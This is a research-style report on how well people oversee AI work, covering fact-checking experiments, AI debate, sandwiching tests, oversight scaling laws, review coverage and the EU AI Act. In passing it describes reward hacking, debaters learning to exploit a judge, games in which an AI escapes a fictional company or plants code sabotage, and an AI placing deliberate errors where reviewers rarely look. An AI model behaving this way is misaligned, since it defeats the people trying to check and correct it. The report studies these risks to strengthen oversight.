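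The amount of information the judge gets from the AI also matters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, and individual human raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing the people the AI's search results and selected quotations raised it to 91.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain may be a little smaller elsewhere.

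Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did worse than unaided raters on sentences the AI had misjudged. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, likewise warns that a rater who receives a persuasive answer may always defer to it.

### Debate between two AIs

In a debate, two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers, each responds to the other's points, and a person or a weaker AI picks the winner. This is meant to help the judge recognise a flaw in a false argument that they couldn't find alone, by having an equally capable opponent point it out.

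In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 debated itself about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer made no clear difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

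The improvement is encouraging, but 57.6% is a poor score when guessing would give 50%. It represents 53 right answers from 92 judges, few enough that it could be luck. Weighted voting among several judges did better, at 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be chance.

AI debate may do more to protect people from bad arguments than to teach them the truth. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease. They switched from a correct to an incorrect answer in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, but only 8.6% of debates.

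Developers could also use debates to train AI by rewarding whichever side convinces the judge. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues in which this training reduced reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. They also cite a study by Wells and colleagues in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### Breaking a task into checkable parts

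Another method is to split work that is too large to judge as a whole into smaller pieces, have someone check each piece, and combine the verdicts. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites research by Lightman and colleagues on mathematical reasoning, in which feedback on every step trained models significantly better than feedback on the final answer alone.

The AI fact-checker in Jain and colleagues' experiment divides a sentence into claims, searches for evidence on each, picks out quotations and rates the claims one by one. On the 280 hardest sentences, seeing the search results and quotations raised individual raters' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When raters also saw the AI's claim-by-claim reasoning, they were not clearly more accurate than when working unaided. The breakdown seems to have been more useful for finding evidence than for persuading people of what the evidence meant.

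Some claims are hard to check this way. One document can confirm that a museum opened in 1932, but no document is likely to confirm that it has never closed. Checking errors also add up. A person who wrongly rejects 2% of sound pieces will raise at least one false alarm in about a third of tasks with 20 sound pieces. Even when every piece is sound, the pieces may not fit together.

### Testing non-experts against experts

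To test these methods, researchers need tasks that the judge can't do but someone else can. They give a non-expert a more knowledgeable AI and an oversight method to use with it, then have experts score the result. This is called sandwiching, because the AI's ability lies between the non-expert's and the experts'. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the idea to software, with experts assessing how closely the AI's work matches what a non-expert user wanted.

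In a hopeful early test by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who talked to an AI outperformed both the AI and people working alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and suggest that, on factual questions, participants may simply have given their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the AI when they didn't. That strategy stops helping once the AI can answer every question the person can.

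Recchia and colleagues then gave 192 people four questions each, covering medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The AI was right on three of each person's four questions. After questioning it, participants were right 71% of the time, significantly less often than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its answer. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions the AI had got wrong, but went wrong on roughly 100 of the 576 it had got right. In 20 of those 72 cases, the AI had given the right answer when the participant asked.

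Reading arguments for both answers beforehand helped people when the AI was wrong, but didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall. The model was old, and current AI would make different mistakes. Still, the method didn't do better than simply accepting the AI's answer, which an oversight method must do to be worth using.

### How success changes with the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what happens as an AI pulls ahead of its overseer. They had AI models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to stop it. They rated the players with Elo scores, the system chess uses, in which the weaker side's chance of winning is

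1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

The gap is the difference in skill at that game. At 0 the chance is 50%, and at 400 it is about 9%. A model's general ability doesn't translate equally into skill at every game, so Engels and colleagues estimated that relationship for each one. They also allowed for oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then helps check the next. Every stage has to succeed, so five stages with a 90% chance each would all succeed only 59% of the time.

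| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Success fell further with larger gaps. Debate looks best, but a judge choosing between two sides could get about half right by guessing. All the players were AI models and the games were simple (the backdoors, for example, were often obvious to humans), so the percentages are a poor guide to how well a human reviewer would do. The large differences between games are more informative because they suggest that the choice of method matters as well as the size of the gap.

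### What the methods ask of people

These methods make the judge's job easier, but they still depend on someone who checks the part that decides the outcome, whose skill stays steady, and who recognizes when a question is beyond their ability. They also work poorly if errors are concentrated in places nobody checks.

Laboratory judges have good reason to pay attention. Recchia and colleagues' participants spent about seven minutes on each question and received £18.16 for the session. Carro and colleagues' debates contained at most 600 words. Professionals have to divide their attention among many tasks, and the developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. The paid testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment were there to write code, so permission prompts interrupted their work. Reading a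 critic's comments or a debate would draw on the same limited attention.

People's skill at checking AI can improve or decline over time. Jain and colleagues' raters improved with practice, from 75.1% to 82.7%, after which the AI's evidence no longer helped them. Showing them its reasoning, verdict and confidence made them worse. People who delegate for years may lose skill, though nobody has measured this directly for checking AI. In both cases, help that worked in the first month may need to be tested again a year later.

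People often misjudge their own limits. Programmers who left a silent defect in the code were nearly as confident as those who fixed it. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants researched an AI's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Carro and colleagues' results are somewhat more hopeful, because judges who felt highly confident after a debate were more often right.

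The last assumption may be the hardest to meet, as Jain and colleagues' figures show. The AI made about 236 errors, of which about 111 were in the 280 sentences sent to people. The other 125 were in sentences where the AI's confidence was high, so nobody reread them. Those 125 errors made up about three-quarters of the errors that remained in the best version of the system. Similarly, the mammogram readers missed more cancers when the software had not marked them.

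### How much a reviewer can cover

Even a skilled and attentive person can't review everything. Suppose agents complete 400 tasks a day and a person can review 40 of them in eight hours, at 12 minutes each. If errors are spread evenly and the person catches 70% of those in the tasks they review, they find 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% of all errors. Perfect checking would raise that only to 10%. Choosing more carefully which tasks to review can raise it much further, as the table shows for a day with 20 errors.

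| How the person chooses the 40 tasks | Errors among them | Errors found | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 1.4 | 7% |
| With a rough guide to risk | 6 | 4.2 | 21% |
| With a good guide to risk | 12 | 8.4 | 42% |
| With a misleading guide | 1 | 0.7 | 3.5% |

Risky tasks may also be harder to check. If the catch rate on the riskiest 40 tasks fell to 40%, the person would still find 24% of all errors, more than three times as many as by choosing tasks at random. A good guide to which tasks are risky is also plausible. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the 15% of sentences selected using the AI's own confidence contained 47% of its errors.

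A person deciding what to check should consider how much harm an error would do as well as how likely it is. In the cost model, a check saves an average of pd(L − r), so the person should choose the tasks with the largest saving per minute of checking. For example, a dashboard might have a 20% chance of an error that wastes an hour, and a payment system a 2% chance of one that wastes 50 hours. With a catch rate of 70%, and ignoring repairs, checking the dashboard saves about eight minutes on average, and checking the payment system saves 42.

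People overseeing an AI may at first try to check everything. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops on overseeing an AI that graded students' tests. Most participants initially set out to regrade every test by hand. Later they proposed looking at extreme scores, unusual answers, and cases where a student would fail if the AI gave too few points.

Meta's RADAR system uses a risk score to send riskier code changes to human reviewers, and lets AI review and automatic checks approve the rest. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that RADAR-approved changes were reversed a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often. RADAR handled the safer changes, so they should have caused fewer problems whoever reviewed them. The figures suggest that the risk score works, but they don't show that AI reviews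 code better than people do.

Checking a sample of an AI's work at a rate suited to accidental errors does not assure people that they will catch deliberately hidden errors, because the AI may put those where people are least likely to look.

### Where people should put their effort

One response is to keep people reviewing what AI produces, and the strongest argument for this is that people notice things AI reviewers overlook. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three AI reviewers on changes to instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. Human reviewers had raised 1,912 valid concerns about these changes. Each AI reviewer raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of them, and all three together raised 6.9%. The AI reviewers commented more on formatting and broken references, while people more often noticed that something was missing, untrue or out of date.

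Another person might not have raised many of these concerns either, so the percentages exaggerate the weakness of AI review. AI reviewers do well on some other kinds of error. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a study of research paper reviews, several models together found 83.3% of planted errors. But the people in that study contributed more of the high-level criticism, and the flaws behind such criticism are hard to plant.

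Human review is hard to rely on because there is so much to review. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that code output per engineer grew by 200% in a year, and that customers say many changes get skimmed rather than read closely. If engineers spend the same time reviewing three times as much code, each line gets a third of the attention. *RADAR at Meta* (2026) reports that changes per developer rose by 51% while reviewing capacity stayed flat. Checking 400 tasks a day at 50 minutes each, the time OpenAI's contractors spent on an answer, would take 42 people working full-time.

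Machines could instead review first, while people work on specifications, tests, limits on what agents may do, and audits of finished work. A good test or a restriction on deleting data applies to all 400 tasks, whereas reading one change protects only that change. Machine review also covers work that people had been neglecting. After Anthropic introduced its AI reviewer, which leaves final approval to people, the share of code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%.

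Suppose an AI reviewer catches 16 of the day's 20 errors and a person audits 40 of the roughly 384 tasks it passes. About 3.7 errors get through, compared with 18.6 when the person reviews a random 40 tasks without AI. But the person finds an error only about once every three and a half days, so they get little practice at spotting errors and little warning if the AI reviewer gets worse.

The main weakness of this arrangement is that the AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI it reviews. At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes the code and reviews it. When Trębacz and colleagues gave the reviewer less computing time, the share of known bugs it caught dropped faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. They found no sign that the reviewer was becoming less effective overall, but they had only indirect measures. A mistaken specification is also dangerous, because the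 code, the tests and the AI review may all conform to it. In the study of instruction files, AI reviewers missed much of what people found, which suggests that people should read specifications closely themselves.

Others would limit AI's autonomy to what people can check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. More automation can widen this gap by increasing the need for oversight, or narrow it by giving overseers better tools.

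In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) treat human verification as the scarce input when carrying out a task costs almost nothing. As computing gets cheaper, AI can do more kinds of work, but people's time to verify it stays limited, so some work becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A company may still profit from using AI for such work, because it keeps the gains while customers and the public bear much of the risk. Catalini and colleagues also warn that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence, and that automating junior work reduces the supply of future experts who could do the checking.

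They want heavy investment in verification tools and liability rules that make companies pay for the harm they cause, rather than for AI to stop there. Their argument is a theoretical model, and it probably makes the effort of checking look more fixed than it is. A proof checker can reduce 60 pages of reading to two. But their account of the incentives is persuasive, because the support-team example shows the same incentives on a smaller scale.

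The best reason to limit AI autonomy is that a limit doesn't depend on people catching errors at a rate they have never achieved. Its main weakness is that useful work is lost. If every task needed human review, the team in the example could use 40 agent tasks a day and would give up the other 360, many of them good, while a competitor might keep using such work. Nobody can say exactly where the limit lies either, because it depends on catch rates that few organisations measure. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action.

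A limit would be much less burdensome if it covered only irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API appeared irreversible, and a person could properly read eight requests in every thousand. Claude classified the actions and couldn't see everything that happened afterwards, so the true share may be higher, but even several times that number would be manageable. For reversible actions, machine review with human audits looks like the better use of people's time, provided someone regularly measures what both the machine and the auditors miss.

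### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, as well as safety components of some regulated products. An ordinary coding agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration,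 border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

None of this applies yet, because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. The law firm Cooley identifies that law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now says the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses (Annex III) and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products (Annex I).

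Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act's provision on automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt it will do much to reduce that bias. The Act requires only that providers enable awareness of the bias, although the bias occurs in the organisations that use the system, where workload and working conditions also matter. Enforcement will also be difficult, because proving that someone relied too much on an AI often requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

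The experiments support doubts that awareness of an AI's fallibility is enough to protect people from its errors. Jain and colleagues warned raters in several places that the AI's information could mislead them, but raters who saw its reasoning and verdict still made errors by following it. Recchia and colleagues' participants knew that the AI was sometimes wrong, yet they did worse than they would have by always agreeing with it.

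Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias, and want both providers and the organisations using AI to be accountable. These standards could require tests with planted errors. An inspector can count how many of 50 planted errors a doctor caught, but can't tell from a hospital's records whether the doctor was aware of automation bias.
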